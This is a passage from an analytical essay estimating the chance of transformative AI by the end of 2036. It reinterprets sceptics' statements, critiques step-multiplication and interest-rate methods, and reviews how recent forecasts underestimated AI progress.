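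He may have meant something weaker. Some accounts have him saying "at least a decade", which sounds like the early end of a range. If 2035 is the year by which he gives AGI a 10% chance, his probability for the end of 2036 is 12% or 13%. Or he may have used "a decade" to mean "not soon", the kind of default answer that worried Muehlhauser. In that case, it can't be used to calculate a probability.

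In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are even vaguer about timing. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and rearrange their work around it. If "decades" means a median of 2055, the formula gives a 9% to 17% probability of transformative AI by the end of 2036. If it means a median of 2065, the probability is 4% to 11%.

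| Person | Event | Statement, and how to read it | Chance by the end of 2036, σ = 0.8 | Chance by the end of 2036, σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | Median 2032 | 74% | 68% |
| Karpathy | AGI | "A decade", as a median | 56% | 55% |
| Erdil | AI does all remote work | Median 2045 | 21% | 28% |
| Karpathy | AGI | "A decade", as the 10% point | 13% | 12% |
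| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms economy and society | "Decades", as a median of 2055 | 9% | 17% |

These percentages depend on the assumed log-normal curve, which suits some of these sceptics better than others. Erdil extrapolates trends that could run faster or slower than he expects, so it is reasonable to put some probability on much earlier dates than his. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption has a speed limit. That view implies less probability on the early years than the curve gives, so the percentages for them are probably too high.

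Automating all remote work is also a different event from transformative AI. It might come first, since much of science happens in laboratories, or later, if AI doubles the pace of research before it can do every remote job. So Erdil's 21% to 28% may be too high or too low as a probability of transformative AI.

### Doubts about the method

Many sceptics have never offered a date. They doubt that today's methods can produce AGI at all. The most commonly cited figure for this doubt comes from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

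That question had no deadline, and it left out everything researchers might invent in the meantime. To get from the answers to a forecast, we need two further probabilities:

P(by 2036) = w · a + (1 − w) · b

Here w is the chance that current approaches are enough, a is the chance of AGI by 2036 if they are, and b is the chance of AGI by 2036 if they aren't. If the 76% would put w at 10% on average and everyone else at 60%, the overall average is 22%. With that average, if a is 50% and b is 10%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 19%.

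On a harsher reading, the 76% meant a 3% chance and the rest meant 50%. Then w falls to 14%, and the forecast drops below 10% if b is under about 3%. So the survey could fit a very low forecast, but only if one also believes that no new approach will succeed within ten years, which the survey didn't cover.

Some prominent people think that current methods fall short but that AGI is close. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named three missing breakthroughs: continual learning, world modelling, and deliberate reasoning and planning. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that he still expected AGI within three to five years. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are far from AGI. He gave his own research plan, published in 2022, a 25% chance of success within eight years, though it isn't clear that success meant AGI. Jeff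 Hawkins, whose company Numenta models its AI on the brain, thought that, "optimistically", a machine that thinks like a person might take only a few years.

Researchers with a rival approach have reasons to be hopeful about it, and one critic of AGI forecasts suggests treating such dates as goals, not predictions, which seems right. But a sceptic who relies on these researchers' authority to claim that language models will fail can't then ignore what they say about the alternatives.

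Yann LeCun is the most prominent sceptic. He won the Turing Award for helping develop the neural networks behind modern image recognition, and he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs. In an interview in *AI for the Real World*, he answered "Absolutely no" when Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence.

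He argues that language models can't predict what their actions will do, because they learned about the world from text. He compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through vision alone. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because people born blind grow up intelligent without this visual data, although they still learn how objects behave through touch and hearing.

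LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols really is most of the reasoning. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his point that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can. But his exception matters a great deal for transformative AI, because a system that can't clear a table might still be good enough at programming and mathematics to speed up AI research. LeCun himself expects AI to help make tremendous progress in fields such as materials science.

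LeCun's own history suggests that a replacement would take a long time. He has worked on systems that learn to predict the physical world for more than 15 years, and he says he spent the first ten essentially failing because he was trying to predict every pixel of a video. His present approach predicts a simplified description of the scene and leaves out unpredictable details.

Replacement could happen faster now because researchers have far more to work with. In 2018, when language models were an obscure research topic, there were far fewer chips, the software for training large networks was cruder, and few engineers knew how to run it across thousands of machines. A new idea could use today's chips, software and expertise from the start. Its developers could also raise money quickly, as AMI Labs did when it raised over $1 billion. These are good reasons to put b well above zero, but not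 to choose 10% over 3%.

### Sceptics who give no date

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. In September 2026, just after Elon Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he seriously doubted it. He offered to bet a million dollars and pointed out that Musk had made a similar prediction in 2024 for the end of 2025.

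Marcus says much less about the 2030s. A week later, he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines were not yet superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually". If he gives AGI practically no chance before 2028, a yearly chance of only 1.2% from then on would give a 10% chance by the end of 2036. His statements are consistent with a forecast above or below 10%.

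His best-known bet doesn't settle the matter either. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Ordinary people could do some of them, but others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, would take exceptional ability. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. These odds favour Brundage only if AI's chance of success is above 91% (20,000/22,000), and they favour Marcus at any lower probability. We can therefore infer that Brundage was very confident, but almost nothing about how confident Marcus was. The two later added a note explaining that the odds came from Brundage's confidence and shouldn't be read as a lack of confidence on Marcus's part.

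François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. That is a delay from an earlier, unstated date, though people quote it as a long forecast. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2025, a ten-year delay would still put it before 2036.

Other sceptics object to the concept of AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, call it flawed in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), partly because people aren't truly general themselves. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed people at any important task people do, and that can also do useful things people can't. Such a system would surely be transformative, so rejecting the term "AGI" isn't evidence about whether something equally powerful will arrive by 2036.

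### Who is below 10%

LeCun's statements do imply a probability below 10%, at least for human-level AI. In April 2026 he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that it was almost certainly much harder than people think, because it always had been for the past 70 years. If that means practically no chance before April 2031, a yearly chance of 1.8% afterwards would still reach 10% by the end of 2036, so this statement alone doesn't put him below 10%.

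In earlier remarks, Yann LeCun said human-level AI would take five to ten years if everything went perfectly, which was "almost certainly not going to happen". On another occasion he said it would take at least a decade and probably much more. If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave human-level AI about a 5% chance within ten years. His timeline seems to shift, though. While still at Meta he also said "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI clearly not in the next*, so "five years" may be his usual way of saying that something isn't close.

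*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* is even more sceptical, giving AGI essentially no chance within seven years. The essay argues that reinforcement learning needs tasks that software can grade automatically, which few human tasks are, and that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics whose solutions could not have been in its training data, which counts against the second argument. But computers can check proofs, so the argument about grading still stands. Someone who accepts it would have to give AGI at least a 2.6% chance each year from 2033 to 2036 to reach 10% by the end of 2036, and nothing in the argument supports a chance that high. Baumann held a similar view, with his estimate of 1–2% for the decade from 2018.

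Narayanan and Kapoor probably belong below 10% too, given the limit they see on how fast AI can be adopted. Their forecast is especially relevant because it concerns AI's effects on the world, which define transformative AI, while LeCun's concerns matching human intelligence. It also depends least on how capable AI becomes. Even if AI surpassed every expert in 2030, they could still expect hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to reorganise around it. Their argument is weakest for research inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools at once. If that research doubled the pace of scientific progress, the AI would count as transformative long before hospitals had reorganised.

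## Methods that give less than ten percent

LeCun and most other sceptics don't calculate a probability, so it is hard to find the assumption behind their doubts. Other low forecasts include a calculation. Davidson's count of calendar years gives a probability of less than 3% for AGI by the end of 2036, and AI researchers' answers about automating every occupation give just under 10%. The lowest figures come from multiplying the probabilities of all the events that transformative AI would require.

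### Multiplying the necessary steps

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took human cost to be $25 an hour and listed ten things that would have to happen.

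| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Someone invents and mass-produces cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
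| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The figure for 2036 would be even lower, because they thought such AI, if it came by 2043, would probably come late in the period.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten factors, so moderate disagreements about each one can compound into a large disagreement about the product. If we cut the chance of failure at every step by a quarter, so that 60% becomes 70% and 16% becomes 37%, the product rises from 0.4% to 2.9%. If we halve the chance of failure at every step, it rises to 12%, thirty times their estimate.

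Yudkowsky calls the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who lists enough steps can make almost any event look improbable, especially if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there are five steps and two equally likely worlds. In one world AI progress is easy and each step has a 90% chance, and in the other it is hard and each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is almost 30%, nearly all of it from the easy world.

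Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, would have been much lower if they had not assumed that someone had already invented AGI. That is the right procedure, but it is hard to carry out by intuition. In the two-world example, the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, because each success is further evidence of being in the easy world. Their first five estimates are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. The later steps may be harder, so this doesn't prove a mistake, but the estimates show little of the rise that shared causes should produce.

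Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that success at one step can also make up for a shortfall at another. A very efficient algorithm needs fewer chips, and very capable AI can make do with worse robots. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and answering "one in 32" because each of the five would have to be above its own average, when the right answer is one in two. He also asked what the 70% for wars measured, since a war would only delay AGI. Sanders explained that it was the chance of avoiding a war bad enough to delay AGI past 2043, and that he and his co-author had rated the risk of such a war high because they expected AGI to arrive with little time to spare. If AGI turned out to be easy, a few years' delay would seldom push it past 2043, so the last five probabilities partly double-count the pessimism in the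 first five.

The researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the list contained events that could derail AGI but none that could put it back on course, such as a government crash programme. Sanders agreed that they had given no explicit probability to such events and that including them would produce much higher numbers.

Events since 2023 have not settled any of the ten steps outright. Three and a half of the twenty and a half years have passed without a derailment. If the risk was spread evenly, that raises the chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 45%, and the total probability to 0.47%. Chip production has progressed furthest, and Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. Even if the steps for chips and algorithms were treated as certain, the total would rise only to 1.7%.

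The cost of running an AGI then matters most. The 16% probability for this step comes from an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure behind Cotra's lowest anchor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for early AGIs that need much less than this, or much more. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. Raising that probability from 16% to 36%, and keeping their original numbers for the other steps, gives a product of 0.9%.

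Most of the gap between 0.4% and 10% comes from the contest's threshold for transformative AGI. AI could double the pace of science without good robots or enough chips to replace the world's workers. It could also do so while costing far more than $25 an hour, since companies would pay a great deal for a first-rate researcher. Without those three steps, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9% by 2043. That is slightly too high, because some limit on cost would remain. Spread evenly over the period, it gives about 4.5% for the ten years to the end of 2036. Citing Sanders's 0.4% as a forecast that nothing transformative will happen misrepresents his view. He said that the odds of AGI by 2043 were much higher than those of transformative AGI as the contest defined it, and that he expected AI to "wildly change the face of human life and work" over the next decades.

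### What interest rates imply

Investors who expected transformative AI soon would have reason to save less now, and interest rates should show it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, made this argument at the start of 2023. They use a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it. If people expect AI to make everyone rich soon, they have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If they expect AI to kill everyone soon, saving is pointless, and rates also rise. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the real rate would rise from 3% to 31% if people were certain that growth would be 30% a year instead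 of 2%.

Because investors are uncertain about AI, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year in the model. If it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. Until then, growth stays at 1.8% a year. A 45% chance of arrival by 2043 adds about 3 percentage points to the 30-year real rate, a 20% chance adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5. Under the model's assumed yearly pattern, those forecasts correspond to a 29%, 12% and 6% chance of arrival by the end of 2036.

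The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% the model gives with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points. Chow and colleagues therefore concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years, though they said nobody could work out an exact probability from the rates.

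For a decade, the ten-year rate is a better guide than the 30-year rate, which also depends on what investors expect in the 2040s. We can estimate the effect with the same inputs. Let R be the value investors place on a dollar repaid in ten years, divided by the value they would place on it if transformative AI were impossible. Then

R = P(no arrival) + 0.85 · Σ P(arrival in year t) · (1.018/1.30)^(10 − t)

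Extra yearly return ≈ −ln(R)/10

The sum runs over the ten years. The early years contribute little because a dollar is worth little to people who have already had several years of 30% growth. The missing 15% covers extinction, after which a dollar is worth nothing.

| Chance of arrival within ten years | Added to the ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 4.2 points |

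An extra 4.2 points would be hard to miss, since real rates in the authors' data never exceeded 5%. But an extra 0.7 points would be easy to miss, because other causes can move rates by more than that. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. So if the model is right, interest rates are good evidence against a 50% chance of transformative AI within a decade but almost no evidence against a 10% chance.

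Rates have also risen since the argument appeared. Yang (2026) reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that in September 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.653%, the highest since 2008. The ten-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so it has risen by slightly more than a 10% chance of transformative AI would explain. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the 30-year real yield had reached about 3% by August. To be consistent, anyone who took the low rates of 2022 as a sign that investors expected no dramatic change should take the higher rates as a sign that investors have begun to expect one.

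There are simpler explanations for the rise. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, twice as much as in the whole of 2025, and the American government is borrowing about 6% of GDP. Robertson also cites strong growth and expected increases in central bank rates. Inflation expectations are not the main cause, since *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the increase in ten-year rates since February is in real rates. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) points out that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, which is odd if AI had been pushing yields up. Yields had fallen during an October sell-off of AI shares, but MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes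 that to investors rushing into safe assets.

A more direct test is how yields change when investors get news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

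In the simplest model, this would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange reaction to better AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains may go mostly to people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off. Rich households may save much of their gains and bid up the price of bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which is right, but they think the reaction shows that investors take transformative AI seriously.

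The pattern may be fragile. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of the paper, also finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, whose weights companies keep private. But it finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. With both kinds included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

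Theory does not settle the direction either, since the economist Caleb Maresca has published models that point both ways. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect to control AI labour in proportion to their wealth, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise. In a 2026 paper, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, growth speeds up from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that the original equation wrongly treats growth as a single quantity. If AI leads to a treatment that adds decades to life, for instance, people might save more now to afford it.

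Chow and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefits across the whole economy, and that the wealthy, who hold most of the bonds, would have the most influence on rates. They also challenged people with short timelines to bet on rising rates, estimating that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds. The winnings would be worth little if AI made everyone rich or killed everyone soon afterwards. They replied that a bettor can collect earlier, as soon as other investors change their minds, unless AI takes over almost overnight. Someone who made that bet at the end of 2022 would have been right that rates would rise, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to transformative AI.

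### Economists' estimates of growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches low numbers by adding up the work that AI can take over. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts his modest estimate of near-term productivity gains, published in 2025, with models in which extensive automation changes how the economy grows. The core of a task-based estimate is a multiplication:

Productivity gain ≈ share of work AI takes over × average saving on that work

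If firms hand AI 5% of their work, measured by cost, over ten years and save 15% on it, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, too little for most people to notice. If they hand over half of their work and save 60% on it, productivity rises by about 30%, or 2.7% a year.

This kind of estimate can be right about office chatbots but still be a poor guide to whether AI will be transformative by 2036. Its inputs describe what AI can do profitably in the near term, so it leaves out much more capable AI. It also counts only savings on existing work, and so omits the new products and methods that would arrive faster every year if AI speeds up invention. The small effects measured so far, which Carollo and Furman both report, support Acemoglu's inputs for the present. They are weak evidence about the 2030s, because a system able to do research would have had no effect on the economy before it existed.

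Bottlenecks are a better reason for expecting slow growth even with very capable AI. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, and people must do the rest at the old pace, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5, because the remaining fifth still takes as long as before. If AI could do 90% of all work at no cost, output would rise tenfold at most. Spread over a decade, that would be growth of 26% a year, but growth would then fall back unless AI took over the remaining work too. This is a serious objection to forecasts of lasting explosive growth, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2026 analysis in which Davidson finds the conditions for such growth demanding, even if AI automates AI research.

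Doubling the pace of research requires much less. Under the formula, doubling is impossible if f is below 50%, but it takes only a sixfold speed-up if f is 60%. Someone who relies on bottlenecks to put transformative AI below 10% therefore has to be more than 90% sure that AI will not take over most research work by 2036. That confidence may be reasonable for medicine, where better analysis cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. It is harder to be that sure about fields where most of the work is done on a computer.

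Economic history also gives low figures. Growth has sped up sharply twice, after the invention of farming and during the industrial revolution. Two accelerations in about 12,000 years imply a 0.2% chance of another per decade. Davidson's weighting counts ancient years for much less, so the period since 5000 BC is equivalent to about 290 modern years. That period contains one acceleration, which gives about 3.4% for the next ten years. Laplace's rule, applied to 200 years of fairly steady growth, gives 4.7%.

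None of these three calculations uses any information about AI, so they work best as starting points, like Davidson's priors. They also count an acceleration only when it appears in economic output, which took generations in the industrial revolution. AI could double the pace of science in 2034 and barely change the growth figures for 2036.

Some newer work on growth is less cautious. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from industry forecasts and the investment of large American technology companies that expected GDP growth is high but very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues also treat AI investment as informed bets by people with money at stake. But companies can hope to make large profits without transforming the economy, so their spending is weaker evidence about growth than about demand for their products. The LEAP experts gave a 35% chance that AI would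 matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, which is very hard to reconcile with productivity gains of under 1% in a decade.

### Asking how far each field has come

In 2012 Robin Hanson, the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, described a way to forecast AI from past progress. He asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. Researchers know the history of their subfield better than the future of the whole field, so these answers should be more reliable than the dates they predict in surveys.

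The forecast then assumes that progress continues at the same pace. A subfield that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years to finish, and one that covered 5% needs another 380. With a median of 180 years from 2012 and the two spreads from the calculations about sceptics, the chance of arrival in the ten years to the end of 2036 is between 0.5% and 2.4%.

This method's low estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of a constant pace. If a subfield had covered 10% of the distance by 2012 and its speed doubled every ten years from then on, it would reach human level in about 2050. If its speed doubled every five years, it would get there around the end of 2035. The same researcher's answer is therefore compatible with a date in this ten-year window and, at a constant pace, with one in the 2190s. Computing power, the most important input, has grown much faster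 than either rate.

Researchers also gave these answers before deep learning transformed image recognition. Anyone working on translation, programming or mathematics today would surely report more progress over the past twenty years than their predecessors reported in 2012. It is unclear what a tenth of the way to human level means, since AI ability has no scale with equal units. Researchers looking at unsolved problems may underestimate how many of them a single method will solve.

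The table gives each method's threshold and the probability it implies for the end of 2036. The figure for the multiplied steps is an upper limit. The other probabilities are conversions based on the assumptions described above.

| Method | Threshold | Date made | Chance by the end of 2036 | Source of the low figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten multiplied steps | AI does nearly all work for $25 an hour or less | 2023 | Under 0.4% | Strict threshold, plus pessimism at each step |
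| The same, without robots, mass production or the cost limit | Human-level AI at any price | 2023 | About 4.5% | Pessimism at each step |
| Real interest rates | Growth of 30% a year, or extinction | 2023 | Well below 50%, but 10% is possible | Evidence, interpreted with a disputed model |
| Task-based productivity | None, since it measures savings on existing work | 2025 | No figure | Assumes AI stays much as it is |
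| Past accelerations of growth | Growth speeds up as in the industrial revolution | 2026 | 0.2–4.7% | Leaves out all evidence about AI |
| Progress within subfields | Human-level ability | 2012 | 0.5–2.4% | Old evidence and a constant pace |

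## Correcting forecasts that have run too slow

Several of the lowest estimates for 2036 date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since improved faster than most people expected. Anyone who still finds a low estimate reasonable has to decide whether to raise it, given that similar forecasts have underestimated progress. That depends on which forecasts were wrong and how relevant they were to transformative AI.

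### The recent record

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including some he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. He had predicted, more optimistically than most of the panel, that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had expected in about 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a similar forecast, in which experts gave even odds of a 55% score by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

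| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most LEAP panelists | 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
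| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon measured was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median forecasts were 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Those medians imply that the horizon would take about three years to double, whereas METR's 50% horizon had been doubling about every four months. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have extrapolated the trend.

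Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that when scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

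The timing of Todd's scoring makes forecasts look somewhat slower than they were. A forecast for the end of 2026 is already known to be too slow if AI passed the predicted level in April, but no one can tell that a forecast was too fast until the year is over. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may still prove too high.

An older set of forecasts shows the same error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and domain experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence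 than four unrelated ones would be, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

The tournament's forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

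Forecasters who already expected rapid progress needed little correction. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, predicted that year's scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI found that their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), too low for a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%), and too high for a standard programming test (88% against 81%). People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of benchmark scores was not enough to tell which group had the better timeline.

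AI researchers' forecasts have not always been too slow. In 2016, Grace's first survey collected their forecasts for 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these forecasts in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and found them "just right" overall.

### The surprise in mathematics

The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054.

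On 8 September 2026, 28 years earlier than forecast, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

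Forecasters who followed AI more closely also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

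Some of the evidence was available in advance. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists who gave high probabilities cited Google DeepMind's remarks about its work on Navier–Stokes, while those who gave low probabilities ignored or dismissed the remarks. Even in mid-2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and publication can add years.

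These results weaken one argument for distant dates. Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that people can forecast progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it needs a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI can now supply some insights of that kind, so a forecaster who thinks AGI needs a missing idea has less reason to assume that people must find it without AI's help.

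The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and a computer could check the proof, whereas nobody can say what idea is still needed for AGI, if one is. Many mathematical problems also remain unsolved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports solutions to ten of the 49 open problems that Epoch AI had collected, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

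### Forecasts that came too early

The most famous failed forecasts were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. *Timeline of AI timelines* dates this to 1965 and Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960, so the deadline passed in the 1980s either way.

Muehlhauser checked the original texts and found that people often exaggerate this early optimism. Simon expected people to keep their jobs in rough manual work and face-to-face services, where he thought machines would have the smallest advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser also concluded that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, not human-level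 AI.

Even so, many early experts were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. Both periods have passed, so about six in ten respondents were wrong.

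Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In the predictions they collected, 34% of experts' forecasts and 39% of non-experts' put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. This suggests that experts and laypeople were guessing in similar ways, and that a forecast of "about twenty years" is weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

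Since AGI hasn't arrived, every AGI forecast that has come due was too early. Forecasts that are too late can't be proven wrong until AGI exists, so this record doesn't show that experts are biased toward early dates. A fair test of that bias needs events that could have happened before or after the predicted date.

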